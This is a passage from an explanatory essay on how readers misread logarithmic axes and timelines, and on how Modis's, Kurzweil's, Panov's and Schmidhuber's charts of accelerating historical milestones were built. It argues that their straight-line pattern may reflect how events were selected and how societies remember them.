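The linear axis was better for describing the data, and the logarithmic axis was better for recognising where it was heading. On the linear chart, the Czech curve still looked like Finland's, while on the logarithmic chart people only had to compare slopes. Students struggled to put a number on the forecast with either axis, guessing too low with the linear one and too high with the logarithmic one. The computer scientists did no better than the linguists overall. With a logarithmic axis, 62 per cent of them read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when the best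 available answer was 300.

Robinson's experiments support the same division. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) had 311 people look for the odd one out among 20 small charts of exponential growth, a task that required no numbers. They found it in 47 per cent of trials on linear scales and 65 per cent on logarithmic ones. The linear scale did better in one case, when a moderately curved trend was hidden among nearly straight ones, because a bend is easy to spot among straight lines. Robinson's dissertation, *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale* (2022), reports that the logarithmic scale made people less accurate when they had to estimate large values.

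### Misreading a timeline

On a logarithmic timeline, the same mistakes would affect dates and durations. Suppose the metre-long line counting back from the present has labels only at each factor of ten. The origin of modern humans, 200,000 years ago, is 30 per cent of the way from the 100,000 label to the 1 million label. A reader who assumes the scale is linear between those labels will date it to 371,000 years ago, nearly twice the right age. The same reader will date the extinction of the dinosaurs to 84 million years ago instead of 66 million. This misreading makes any event between two labels look too old, by up to 86 per cent, and the percentage error is largest at about twice the value of the lower label.

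*Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, 2024) reports that people are especially prone to assume even spacing between the main labels on a logarithmic scale when values exceed a million, so this mistake matters most for very long times. The paper connects this tendency with the way we talk about large numbers, using an ordinary number followed by a word such as "million" or "billion".

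Durations may be even harder to judge. In the Lithuanian experiment, 52 per cent of students with the logarithmic axis thought that two rises that looked equal represented the same number of cases. If people treat time as they treat cases, about half would conclude from the metre that as many years passed between the start of farming and Gutenberg's press as between the press and the Web.

Psychologists have also tried to teach large magnitudes without logarithms. In *Dealing with Big Numbers* (2017), Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley tested an exercise they call hierarchical alignment. Learners start with a line representing a short, familiar period, then mark where that period fits on a line of the same length representing a longer one. They repeat this step up to geological time. The exercise improved estimates of large spans of time and distance. It resembles the stacked timelines that Walter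 Alvarez used at Berkeley, but learners work out for themselves how each line fits into the next. Since every line is linear, the result supports nested timelines but does not show whether people would learn as much from a continuous logarithmic one.

### What makes a chart easier to read

A short lesson can help. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides about the scale they had been using, then gave them the same chart again with more labels and gridlines. Among students with the logarithmic axis, the computer scientists' correct readings of a single value rose from 35 per cent to 89, while the linguists' rose only from 50 to 58. When comparing two increases, both groups started at 42 per cent correct; the computer scientists reached 96 and the linguists 73. Students with the linear axis also improved on its weak point, the question about the Czech outbreak, from 61 per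 cent correct to 93. No group tried again without help, so some of the gain may have come from looking more carefully the second time. The students also received the lesson and the new labels together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

A sentence or two of explanation above a logarithmic chart probably isn't enough for people to read it correctly. Romano and colleagues gave participants a brief explanation modelled on those in *The New York Times*, and most of those who saw the logarithmic chart still picked the wrong week.

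Extra tick marks without numbers don't seem to help either. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025), in *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, found no gain in accuracy from them. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the marks but had trouble converting a position into a number, and were least accurate midway between two labels. Numbering the intermediate marks ought to work better. With labels at 1, 2, 5 and 10 million years, and so on, a reader who assumes even spacing between neighbouring labels will be wrong by at most 11 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when only the factors of ten have labels. These figures are calculated, and none of the experiments tested such labels separately from other help.

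Engler and colleagues improved people's forecasts by moving the vertical axis of a logarithmic graph to the right-hand side and extending the time axis to cover the forecast period, so that the numbers were next to where people had to make their estimate. The nearest equivalent for a timeline would be to print dates beside the events.

The labels on a logarithmic timeline should be actual numbers of years rather than their logarithms. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* warns that an axis labelled 3, 4 and 5 to represent 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 looks linear to anyone who misses the word "log". In the ecologists' survey, 84 per cent of respondents preferred actual values on a logarithmic scale, though this doesn't show that they understood them.

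Describing growth by its doubling time also helps. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90 per cent of people gave biased answers when told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, compared with 67 per cent when told that cases doubled every three days. The median answers were 15,000 and 256,000 respectively, and the correct answer was about a million. A timeline could likewise state that each labelled step reaches ten times as far into the past, though the experiment tested wording only for growth rates.

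Showing both scales is common advice, but there is less evidence for it. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear chart or, failing that, both. They considered testing the two together but chose to have larger groups instead, and they suspected that people would simply rely on the linear chart. Brehmer and colleagues suggest starting with a linear timeline and animating the change to a logarithmic one, which would at least show how the two are related. Batziakoudi and colleagues instead split each value into its leading digits and its power of ten and displayed them separately. This made quantities easier to compare in an online experiment, though the data were not dates.

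None of these experiments tested whether readers notice a timeline's zero point. The ecologists' results suggest that many would not. Only 43 per cent answered correctly about the edge of the habitat, which was at distance zero, a point a logarithmic axis can never reach. A title such as "years before 2026" or "years before 2050" would show readers where the counting starts, and a chart that stops short of zero should also mark where it stops.

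## How were the charts of accelerating milestones made?

A chart of accelerating milestones plots a list of dated events, with one point for each milestone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone was, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. If milestones come faster and faster, the points get lower towards the recent end of the chart.

### Four points worked by hand

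Several of the best-known charts use a list of 28 milestones from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives their dates in years before 2000. The fifth milestone is the first multicellular life, at 1,045 million years ago, and the sixth is the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, at 429 million. The gap between them is 616 million years, so the charts plot multicellular life at 1,045 million on the horizontal axis and 616 million on the vertical axis.

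Three more points are calculated the same way. The divergence of chimpanzees and humans is dated to 5.14 million years ago and the first stone tools to 2.21 million years ago, a gap of 2.93 million years. Writing is dated to 4,907 years ago and Greek democracy to 2,437 years ago, a gap of 2,470 years. The Industrial Revolution is dated to 223 years ago and modern physics to 100 years ago, a gap of 123 years.

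The first point would squeeze the other three into a corner on ordinary axes, so both axes have to be logarithmic. The logarithms of the four dates are 9.02, 6.71, 3.69 and 2.35, and those of the four gaps are 8.79, 6.47, 3.39 and 2.09. Each gap's logarithm is between 0.23 and 0.30 less than its date's, so the points lie close to a straight line. This means that each gap is a nearly constant share of the time since the milestone, between 50 and 59 per cent in these four cases.

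The table shows about half of the list. Each gap is the time to the next milestone on the full list, which is not always the next row.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next | Gap as a share of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.4 billion | 5.4 billion | 35% |
| 3 | Origin of life, Solar System and Earth; oldest rocks | 3.97 billion | 1.83 billion | 46% |
| 5 | First multicellular life | 1.05 billion | 616 million | 59% |
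| 6 | Cambrian explosion; first trees and reptiles | 429 million | 218 million | 51% |
| 9 | Asteroid collision; first primates | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 48% |
| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.14 million | 2.93 million | 57% |
| 14 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| 19 | Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| 20 | Techniques for starting fire; first cities | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
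| 21 | Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| 25 | Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 27 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known | – |

On the full list, 26 of the 27 gaps between milestones are 35 to 75 per cent of the earlier milestone's age. No gap could exceed 100 per cent, because the next milestone must already have happened. The most recent gap is the exception, at 90 per cent, partly because ages are counted back from 2000. The transistor's milestone was 50 years old then, but on a chart drawn in 2026 it would be 76, and the same 45-year gap would be only 59 per cent of its age.

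### How Modis merged thirteen lists

Modis first drew up a list of 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered thirteen lists, twelve of them by other people. They include Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a *Scientific American* article on the early universe, and a biochemist's timeline on a university website. Three cover only primates, including humans. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates. Modis added the dates and left out Boyer's last two entries, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, because they lay in the future.

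The thirteenth list was Modis's own. He included it partly because the others covered so little of the twentieth century, and it is the only source for the milestones at 50 and 5 years ago. Sagan's list reaches the present, but the calendar format limits it. Its last 11 entries are 400 to 500 years apart, about one for each second of the calendar, so they show no acceleration over the past 4,800 years.

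Modis counts 302 dates, although the lists in the paper's appendix add up to 283. The lists often give different dates for the same event. Their dates for the appearance of *Homo sapiens* range from 100,000 to 1.7 million years ago, and one list puts the invention of writing at 40,000 years ago, while others put it at about 5,000.

Modis merged the dates by sorting them into a histogram whose intervals get longer further back in time. He chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. Using longer intervals for the more distant past will tend to produce longer gaps between milestones there. Modis says his choice of intervals was not arbitrary, and became obvious after he plotted the dates on several linear graphs with intervals of different sizes.

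The method groups events by date, not subject, which explains some of the odder entries. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, but its milestone is at 54.6 million years ago because, as Modis explains, the date is an average for the whole cluster. The Cambrian explosion shares a cluster with the first trees and reptiles, so its date is about 100 million years too late. The "first use of tools" appears with the first dinosaurs, 211 million years ago. The Big Bang's date combines estimates from 13 to 20 billion years ago, and the histogram lists it as 15,428,571,429 years ago.

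The date for agriculture, 19,200 years ago, is also much too early. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of several of these lists, Korotayev (2018) treats it as a misprint in a magazine version and swaps it with the date for fire-starting techniques, 11,000 years ago. A misprint seems unlikely, since the same date appears in Modis's 2012 chapter and in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). It probably comes from the Cosmic Calendar, whose date for agriculture Modis converted to 19,000 years ago. The swap doesn't change the chart, which uses only the dates, not the labels.

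### Equal importance, and 27 or 28 entries

Modis wanted to measure how the complexity of the universe had grown, and needed a way to get from dates to complexity. Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If every milestone has the same importance I, the complexity added is

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔT is the gap. Modis argues that milestones of the greatest importance must also be of roughly comparable importance, because the differences between them are small next to the average.

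This is a very strong assumption. The gap after the first multicellular life is nearly 14 million times as long as the gap after the transistor, so the formula implies that the transistor's cluster added nearly 14 million times as much complexity as the first multicellular life did. The calculation doesn't measure complexity separately from the dates. Modis's "complexity" is the milestone rate (one divided by the gap) in different units.

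Because the formula uses the gap between each milestone and the next, a list of 28 milestones gives only 27 points. The Internet is last on the list, so it has no gap and no value for complexity. Other versions list only 27 milestones because Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and started with the Milky Way. Korotayev follows Kurzweil and so has 26 gaps.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) also uses the 27-entry version, but describes its dates as years before 2020. That would put the Internet and the human genome, listed as "5 years" ago, in 2015. The error doesn't affect the gaps between milestones, but it misplaces the recent ones on a logarithmic axis. The Internet should be 25 years before 2020, five times as far back.

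Modis has since made a shorter list of 14 human milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates AI to 2023, 28 years after the Internet milestone. The two gaps before that are 46 years each.

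Several older dates have changed too. On the 28-entry list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and tamed fire 230,000 years later. The new list reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000, and widens the gap by three-quarters. The points still fall close to the same line because errors like these make little difference on a log-log chart covering many factors of ten.

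### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the charts famous. It has four of them, on pages 17 to 20, all with the time to the next event on a logarithmic vertical axis. The first, "Countdown to Singularity", has a logarithmic horizontal axis as well. Page 18 repeats it as a semi-log chart, with a linear horizontal axis. Page 19 overlays fifteen lists of key events on log-log axes, and page 20 plots the merged list on the same kind of axes, under the title "Canonical Milestones".

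The log-log chart on page 17 slopes down steadily, while the semi-log chart on page 18 drops suddenly near the end. Suppose Modis's list, without the Big Bang, runs along a linear axis one metre long. The first 90 centimetres contain only the Milky Way, the origin of life, the first complex cells and the first multicellular life, and the gap between milestones shrinks about tenfold. In the last 10 centimetres, the gap shrinks by seven more factors of ten, from 616 million years to 45 years. The last 17 milestones, from the split between chimpanzees and humans to the Internet, all lie within about half a millimetre of the end. This makes the semi-log chart look more dramatic but leaves human history unreadable, whereas every period is legible on the log-log chart.

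Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential. Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic, because the points curve sharply on the chart on page 18 and form a straight line only on log-log axes.

The disagreement is partly about what the horizontal axis should show. Modis's charts use each milestone's number, from 1 to 28, instead of its date. Each gap between milestones is on average a little less than half as long as the one before, so the milestone rate rises by a roughly constant percentage at each step, and the growth looks exponential when plotted against milestone number. Because the steps also get shorter, the same growth is hyperbolic when plotted against time.

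Modis, who says that Kurzweil used his data, is cautious about treating the apparent agreement among the fifteen overlaid lists as strong evidence. By his account, only twelve were independent. He had supplied the dates for one of the others and based another on his own guesses, and the twelve had "heavily biased" both. Most of the lists also cover only part of the period. In his version of the overlay, Modis rescales the lists before comparing them, because a list with more entries has shorter gaps over the same stretch of time.

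The source of the data for pages 17 and 18 is less clear. Modis says that all four charts present the data behind his 28 milestones, while Korotayev could trace only the page 20 chart to Modis and found the source for page 17 "entirely obscure". Korotayev is probably right, because Kurzweil published an early version of the "Countdown" chart in a 2001 essay, the year before Modis's paper. Either way, the page 20 chart redraws Modis's list and doesn't count as a separate finding.

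### Panov's "biospheric revolutions"

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He presented it at an astronomical institute in Moscow in November 2003, without knowing of Modis's work. According to Korotayev, Panov first read Modis's paper in 2018. Panov plotted the rate of milestones, while Kurzweil plotted the time between milestones, so Panov's curve rises towards the present and is a mirror image of Kurzweil's.

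Korotayev compared the two sets of sources and found no overlap. Modis used works in English. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists, 9 were Western works in Russian translation, and only 3 were in English. Korotayev worked from the Russian version of Panov's paper because an English version added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used. The lack of overlap rules out copying, but it doesn't make the two lists fully independent, because Russian and Western scientists share the same geological time scale, and many of Panov's revolutions are the standard boundaries between geological eras or Stone Age cultures.

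The table sets some of Panov's entries beside the nearest ones on Modis's list.

| Panov's revolution | Panov's date | Nearest milestone on Modis's list | Modis's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, Solar System and Earth | 4.0 billion years ago |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | Atmospheric oxygen, first complex cells | 2.1 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million | Cambrian explosion, first trees and reptiles | 429 million |
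| Reptiles take over the land | 235 million | First dinosaurs, mammals and birds | 211 million |
| Dinosaurs die out | 66 million | Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million |
| First stone tools | 2.0–1.6 million | First stone tools, *Homo erectus* | 2.2 million |
| Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 | Rock art | 35,800 |
| Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 | Agriculture | 19,200 |
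| Printing and early manufacturing | 1450–1550 | Renaissance, printing press | about 1460 |
| Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 | Industrial Revolution | about 1777 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | about 1950 |

Only the first and last rows have practically the same date, and in the last row the two lists describe different events. The other rows match only loosely. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov has seven. Only Modis includes the first flowering plants, and only Panov includes the symmetrical stone tools of 400,000 years ago. Korotayev calls the correlation over this period "really weak", and had "lots of complaints" about both authors' dates and choices.

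Yet the charts look much the same. Bellina and colleagues plotted the two lists together, and on log-log axes both follow a straight line with nearly the same slope. They also tried a simpler chart that doesn't use gaps, plotting the running total of milestones against the logarithm of time before the present, and again both lists come out roughly straight. If we take the midpoints of Panov's date ranges, his gaps shrink at every step but one, and a typical gap is about two-thirds of the time since the milestone. For Modis it is about half, as expected from a list with more entries.

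### Schmidhuber's halving series

In a survey of the past and future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) started with a formula and found events to match it, whereas Modis and Panov started with events and calculated the gaps. His formula measures time in human lifetimes of 80 years, counting back from a point around 2040 that he calls Omega. The first milestone comes 512 (2⁹) lifetimes before Omega, and each later one halves the time that remains.

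The first date is therefore 40,960 years before 2040, when modern humans were spreading out of Africa. The next, 256 lifetimes before 2040, marks the bow and arrow, and 128 lifetimes before gives about 8200 BC, for agriculture. Writing and the first high civilisations follow in about 3080 BC, and Greek democracy and science in 520 BC. The year 760 marks printing in China and the spread of Islamic science, and is followed by 1400, 1720, 1880, 1960 and 2000. The year 2000 marks personal computers, the World Wide Web and the end of the Cold War. The series continues with entries for about 2020 and 2030, which were still in the future when Schmidhuber wrote.

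Schmidhuber allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". Some entries fit this margin well, but the one for 1400, eight lifetimes before Omega, covers the Mongol Empire, the invention of gunpowder, the first European ocean voyages, Gutenberg's press and the Reformation. Ten percent of 640 years is 64, so its events should fall between 1336 and 1464. Gutenberg's press fits, but the Mongol Empire at its greatest extent is too early, gunpowder is earlier still, and the Reformation is too late. With this many events to choose from, some are bound to fall near the required date, and Schmidhuber advises taking the list with a grain of salt.

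This series is a base-2 logarithmic timeline with events attached at equal intervals, so unlike a gap-against-time chart, it could only have shown acceleration. Whether history fits it depends entirely on how well the events match the dates, and Schmidhuber offers no statistical test of that.

### The pattern the lists share

Modis also reprints a list of 13 "critical transitions" from a 1998 book by Richard Coren. Coren dates the last two, printing and digital electronics, as years before 2140. The table compares the four lists. Its last column shows how many times further, on average, each milestone is from the zero point than the next one is.

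| List | Entries | First entry | Zero point | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 28 | Big Bang | 2000 | 2.2 |
| Panov | 20 | Origin of life | 2004, from a fit to the list | 2.7 |
| Schmidhuber | 13 | Modern humans leave Africa | 2040 | 2 |
| Coren | 13 | Big Bang | 2140 | 4.5 |

The authors disagree about which events matter, how many to count and where to count from. In all their lists, though, each gap is a roughly constant fraction of the time between the milestone and the zero point, whether the milestone is a new kind of cell or a new kind of machine. This pattern produces the straight line on Kurzweil's log-log charts, and it would spread the milestones fairly evenly along a logarithmic timeline. On a metre-long timeline like those in the earlier sections, Modis's milestones would be about 3.5 centimetres apart on average, with all but the last pair between 2 and 6 centimetres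 apart.

The pattern of shortening gaps doesn't extend back to the beginning of the universe. Modis's list combines the Big Bang, quarks, protons and the first atoms into a single milestone. If these were separate entries, the gaps between them would lengthen, as they do on the timeline that counts forward from the Big Bang. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) therefore treats the first few billion years as a separate phase, in which development slowed down. Even on Modis's merged list, the gap from the Big Bang to the Milky Way is 5.4 billion years and the next is 6.0 billion, the only time a gap is longer than the one before it. Kurzweil's version starts with the Milky Way, so it doesn't show this increase.

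## Is the acceleration in the events or in the choice of events?

The charts alone can't settle this. On all four lists, the gap between successive milestones is a roughly constant fraction of the time between the milestone and the zero point. This pattern could appear because important events really came faster and faster, or because a list-maker chose events at even intervals along a logarithmic timeline, even if important events had happened at a steady rate.

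### A straight line from even spacing

Suppose a list-maker wants to cover billions of years but also include some recent events, and chooses milestones so that each is r times as long ago as the next. If one milestone was t years ago, the next was t/r years ago, and the gap between them is

gap = t − t/r = t(1 − 1/r)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(gap) = log t + log(1 − 1/r)

The last term is the same for every milestone, so the points on a log-log chart of gaps against dates lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. A milestone ten times as old has a gap ten times as long. Changing r only moves the line up or down. If r is 2, every gap is half the milestone's age, and if r is 10, every gap is 90 per cent of it. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), used this argument against Kurzweil's charts a few months after his book came out.

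The derivation doesn't depend on what the events are. At least two solar eclipses happen every year, and they aren't becoming more frequent. But someone could list only the eclipses nearest to 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 512 years ago, and so on down to one year ago. The gaps would be about 2,048 years, then 1,024, then 512, and on a log-log chart eclipses would appear to become more frequent towards the present, along an almost perfectly straight line.

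Few people choose dates as neatly as that, so it's worth checking what happens when the dates are random. Let them fall anywhere in logarithmic time with equal probability, with an average of λ dates per e-fold. (An e-fold is a change in age by a factor of e, about 2.718.) The distance from one date to the next, measured in e-folds, is then a random number X with an average of 1/λ. If one event was t years ago, the next was t × e^(−X) years ago. For random dates of this kind, X follows an exponential distribution, and the average of e^(−X) works out as λ/(1 + λ). So

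average gap = t − t × λ/(1 + λ) = t/(1 + λ)

The average gap is again proportional to t. The points scatter around a line with a slope of 1 instead of lying exactly on it.

Dates at even intervals in years give a very different chart, with the points in a flat line because all the gaps are the same. Twenty-eight milestones spaced evenly from the Big Bang to the present would be about 510 million years apart. If their dates were random, with every year equally likely, the chance of at least one falling in the 11,000 years since farming began would be about 1 in 45,000.

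Because the charts measure time back from the present, the gap between an event t years ago and the next event on the list also can't be longer than t years. Any list that includes recent events must therefore have some low points at the recent end of the chart.

We can learn little even from the average ratio between successive dates, because it depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of entries. Modis's list goes from the Big Bang to the Internet in 27 steps, and its first date is about 3 billion times as far back as its last. The average ratio is therefore the 27th root of 3 billion, or 2.2, whatever events come in between. Panov's average ratio is higher largely because his list has fewer steps.

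### What the charts rule out

The charts do rule out a steady rate for the events on the lists. Those events are far closer together in recent times, and no choice of axes can create that difference. What the charts can't show is why the listed events are closer together, because the number on a list depends on two things:

listed events per year = important events per year × share that the list-maker includes

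A slope of 1 requires the product to vary as 1/t, and many pairs of trends would have that result.

| Important events per year | Share that the list-maker includes | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to 1/t | constant | strong acceleration |
| proportional to 1/√t | proportional to 1/√t | weaker acceleration |
| constant | proportional to 1/t | no acceleration |
| proportional to √t | proportional to 1/(t√t) | slowing down |

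All four rows give the same straight line, so the line isn't evidence that history accelerated. The objection leaves open whether it did, and someone could still argue for acceleration on other grounds.

How closely the points fit the line does little to show whether the acceleration is in the events or in the choice of events. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) calls log-log charts "extraordinarily forgiving", because doubling or halving a value barely moves its point. The gaps on Modis's list span about eight powers of ten, so doubling a gap moves its point by less than 4 per cent of the chart's height.

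An invented list of events shows that a straight line can fit these charts closely even when the events don't steadily accelerate. The first 14 events are a billion years apart, from 14 billion to 1 billion years ago. The other 14 are 357 years apart, starting 5,000 years ago. Neither group accelerates, but a straight line fitted to the 27 intervals between events on log-log axes has a slope of 1.00 and an R-squared of 0.99 (R-squared measures how well a line fits, and 1 is a perfect fit). The chart would show two flat rows of points, which can't be seen from these statistics alone.

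For Modis's own dates, the slope on log-log axes is 0.99, almost exactly what even spacing predicts. The *Special Present fallacy* post instead fits a straight line on linear axes and gets an R-squared of 0.7, which the author's "in-house statistician" considered weak but not absurd. That value is a poor test of the argument because the few oldest milestones determine the fit on linear axes, where all the others are squeezed together near zero.

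### Milestones more regular than chance

Modis's list has about 1.24 milestones per e-fold. If their dates were random in logarithmic time, the gaps would average 45 per cent of the milestone's age but vary a great deal, and about four in ten would be shorter than 35 per cent. None of the 27 gaps on the list is that short. With random dates, the chance of this is less than one in a million.

Such regularity most likely comes from how Modis merged the thirteen lists, with one milestone for each cluster of dates. Events close together relative to their age usually ended up in the same milestone, which would remove most of the short gaps that random dates produce. A real process could also be regular, for example if each breakthrough had to spread widely before the next could begin, but the chart doesn't show whether the regularity comes from such a process or from the merging.

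Critics also object to bundling several events into a milestone that counts as a single event. Modis puts the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants and the first reptiles in one milestone, although they span roughly 200 million years. Another milestone contains the Second World War, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, which span 18 years, from 1939 to 1957. If a recent milestone could also span 200 million years, it could include almost everything from the early dinosaurs to the Internet.

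There is a legitimate reason to treat the two periods differently. Geologists can't date Cambrian events to within 18 years, and often not to within a million, so some merging of ancient events is unavoidable. But poor dating alone would make the gaps between ancient milestones longer, regardless of how fast things were happening at the time.

### Interest, memory and forgetting

The *Special Present fallacy* post suggests that so many people choose events at roughly even logarithmic intervals because they lose interest in events as they recede into the past. On this view, someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. A modern list-maker reduces that whole period to "the Reformation" but gives separate entries to radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet.

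Heinz von Foerster noticed the even spacing as a schoolboy, decades before Kurzweil's charts. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) recalls that he made a timeline because he had trouble remembering dates. The entries became scarcer the further back he went, so he switched to a logarithmic scale to make better use of the space. The end of the dinosaurs then fitted on the same sheet as the conquest of Gaul and the death of Emperor Franz Josef. He found that the dates were "far more nearly uniformly arranged than one should have expected".

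Von Foerster took this as a clue about memory and proposed that people forget at a rate proportional to the amount they still remember. In a Vienna bookshop after the Second World War, he found a psychology textbook with a graph of the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus had measured in the nineteenth century by learning lists of nonsense syllables. The curve didn't fit his equation. Von Foerster then realised that every test gave the learner a chance to relearn part of the list. When he added relearning, the equation fitted Ebbinghaus's data very well. A publisher sent the resulting paper to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who replied that he didn't believe a word of it but could find no error in the mathematics. The publisher decided that only the mathematics mattered and printed the paper.

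Von Foerster's rule doesn't explain his crib sheet, because forgetting a constant percentage each year is exponential decay, which leaves almost no memory of the distant past. Suppose one notable event happens every year and people forget half of any year's events after a century. On average, they would remember 9 events from between 1 and 10 years ago, 62 from between 10 and 100, and 72 from between 100 and 1,000. They would remember only about a seventh of one event from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and practically nothing from before that, including the dinosaurs.

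Even spacing requires much slower forgetting. The chance of remembering an event has to fall in inverse proportion to its age, so that an event ten times as old is one-tenth as likely to be on the list. More recent work on memory has found that forgetting fits a power law better than an exponential, and a power law is at least the right general shape. Societies also relearn, since schools and museums keep teaching people about the dinosaurs. Von Foerster's equation for syllables included relearning, and a version for whole societies might rescue his explanation, but it would also have to produce the right rate of decline.

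In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), which also contains the full halving series, Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that get longer the further back they go. Events from 2 to 4 lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events from 4 to 8 lifetimes ago. This rule gives even spacing on a logarithmic timeline. Only a few important memories would survive the compression. Anyone looking back would then see important events speeding up towards their own time, which Schmidhuber thinks may explain why so many ages have had their prophets of doom.

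He illustrates this with an imaginary historian in 1525, who dates European printing to around 1444, Columbus's voyage to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. Each gap is half the one before. If the pattern continued, the next breakthrough would come in 1528, and history would converge in 1540. The dates are slightly too convenient, since using 1450 for printing and 1517 for the Reformation gives gaps of 42 and 25 years and a convergence around 1554. Either way, a plausible-looking pattern would have led the historian to predict a convergence that didn't happen.

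Schmidhuber is unusual in having supplied both a chart of this kind and one of the best arguments against it. He also admits to a personal motive. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence he expects around 2040, and thinks this may lead him to notice patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others. This bias is separate from uneven memory, and either could distort the choice of events without the other.

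Some evidence supports the part of Schmidhuber's rule that concerns individuals. *The Future Is History* (2021) describes an experiment in which people learned a sequence of stimuli. The researchers then interrupted the sequence and asked which of two items was due sooner. The response times were consistent with a search that starts at the present and moves outwards along a compressed timeline. Earlier experiments found the same pattern when people judged which of two past items was more recent.

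Storing time this way might be useful to a brain. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* describes a computer model of memory that covers exponentially long periods by storing older events less accurately. If a memory has ten slots, the first covering one unit of time and each later one covering twice as much as the one before, it reaches back 1,023 units, whereas ten one-unit slots would reach back only 10. When the researchers tested the model on learning a simple video game, it did better than a memory with a fixed number of recent moments and handled a much wider range of time scales with the same resources.

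These results concern individuals' memory of sequences in a laboratory and moves in a game. The Cambrian explosion isn't part of anyone's personal memory, and geologists and historians decide together, over generations, what goes into textbooks. The explanation of the milestone charts therefore depends mainly on how societies forget. Schmidhuber introduces that part of his rule with "maybe" and offers no measurements. Compressed memory in individuals makes the idea more plausible, but it doesn't show whether events disappear from history books at the rate that even spacing requires.

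### The line that leads to us

PZ Myers, a biologist who writes the blog Pharyngula, objects instead that the biological milestones follow a single line of descent. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes him pointing out that similar divisions exist in the ancestry of cows, whose ancestors kept pace with ours for the first few billion years of the chart. He asks whether they were "on course to the Singularity" and whether they still are.

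Humans and cattle shared the same ancestors until roughly 90 million years ago, so the first eight milestones on Modis's list belong to both. A list for cattle could continue with the first hoofed mammals, the first ruminants, the first members of the cattle family and the first wild oxen. Biologists classify living things in groups within groups, and the smaller groups are usually younger. A list that follows these groups down to any living species will therefore approach the present, and dividing the last few groups more finely will shorten the last few gaps.

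Myers's objection is a strong argument against the idea that evolution was heading towards a particular outcome. Humans and cattle share the same milestones for billions of years, and someone who had drawn the chart 90 million years ago could not have told from it which descendants, if any, would develop technology. But the list for cattle runs out of purely biological events a couple of million years ago, and after that it can only continue with human ones, such as domestication. The objection doesn't apply to the 16 entries in Modis's list from the first stone tools onwards, which make up more than half the total.

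Modis accepts that the list is about us. He acknowledges that his analysis overlooks how complexity has evolved in the rest of the universe, but says that "the human point of view is all that counts". He appeals to the anthropic principle, which in its weak form holds that whatever we observe must be compatible with our being here to observe it. This explains why our past contains the events that made us possible, but not why those events should be the most important ones or why they should come faster over time.

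The human viewpoint is easier to defend for the narrower question of how quickly people will develop new technology, since human inventions are relevant to it, unlike the evolution of cattle. But restricting the list to the human line doesn't remove the bias towards recent events. Someone interested only in human history can still give the twentieth century more attention than the sixteenth.

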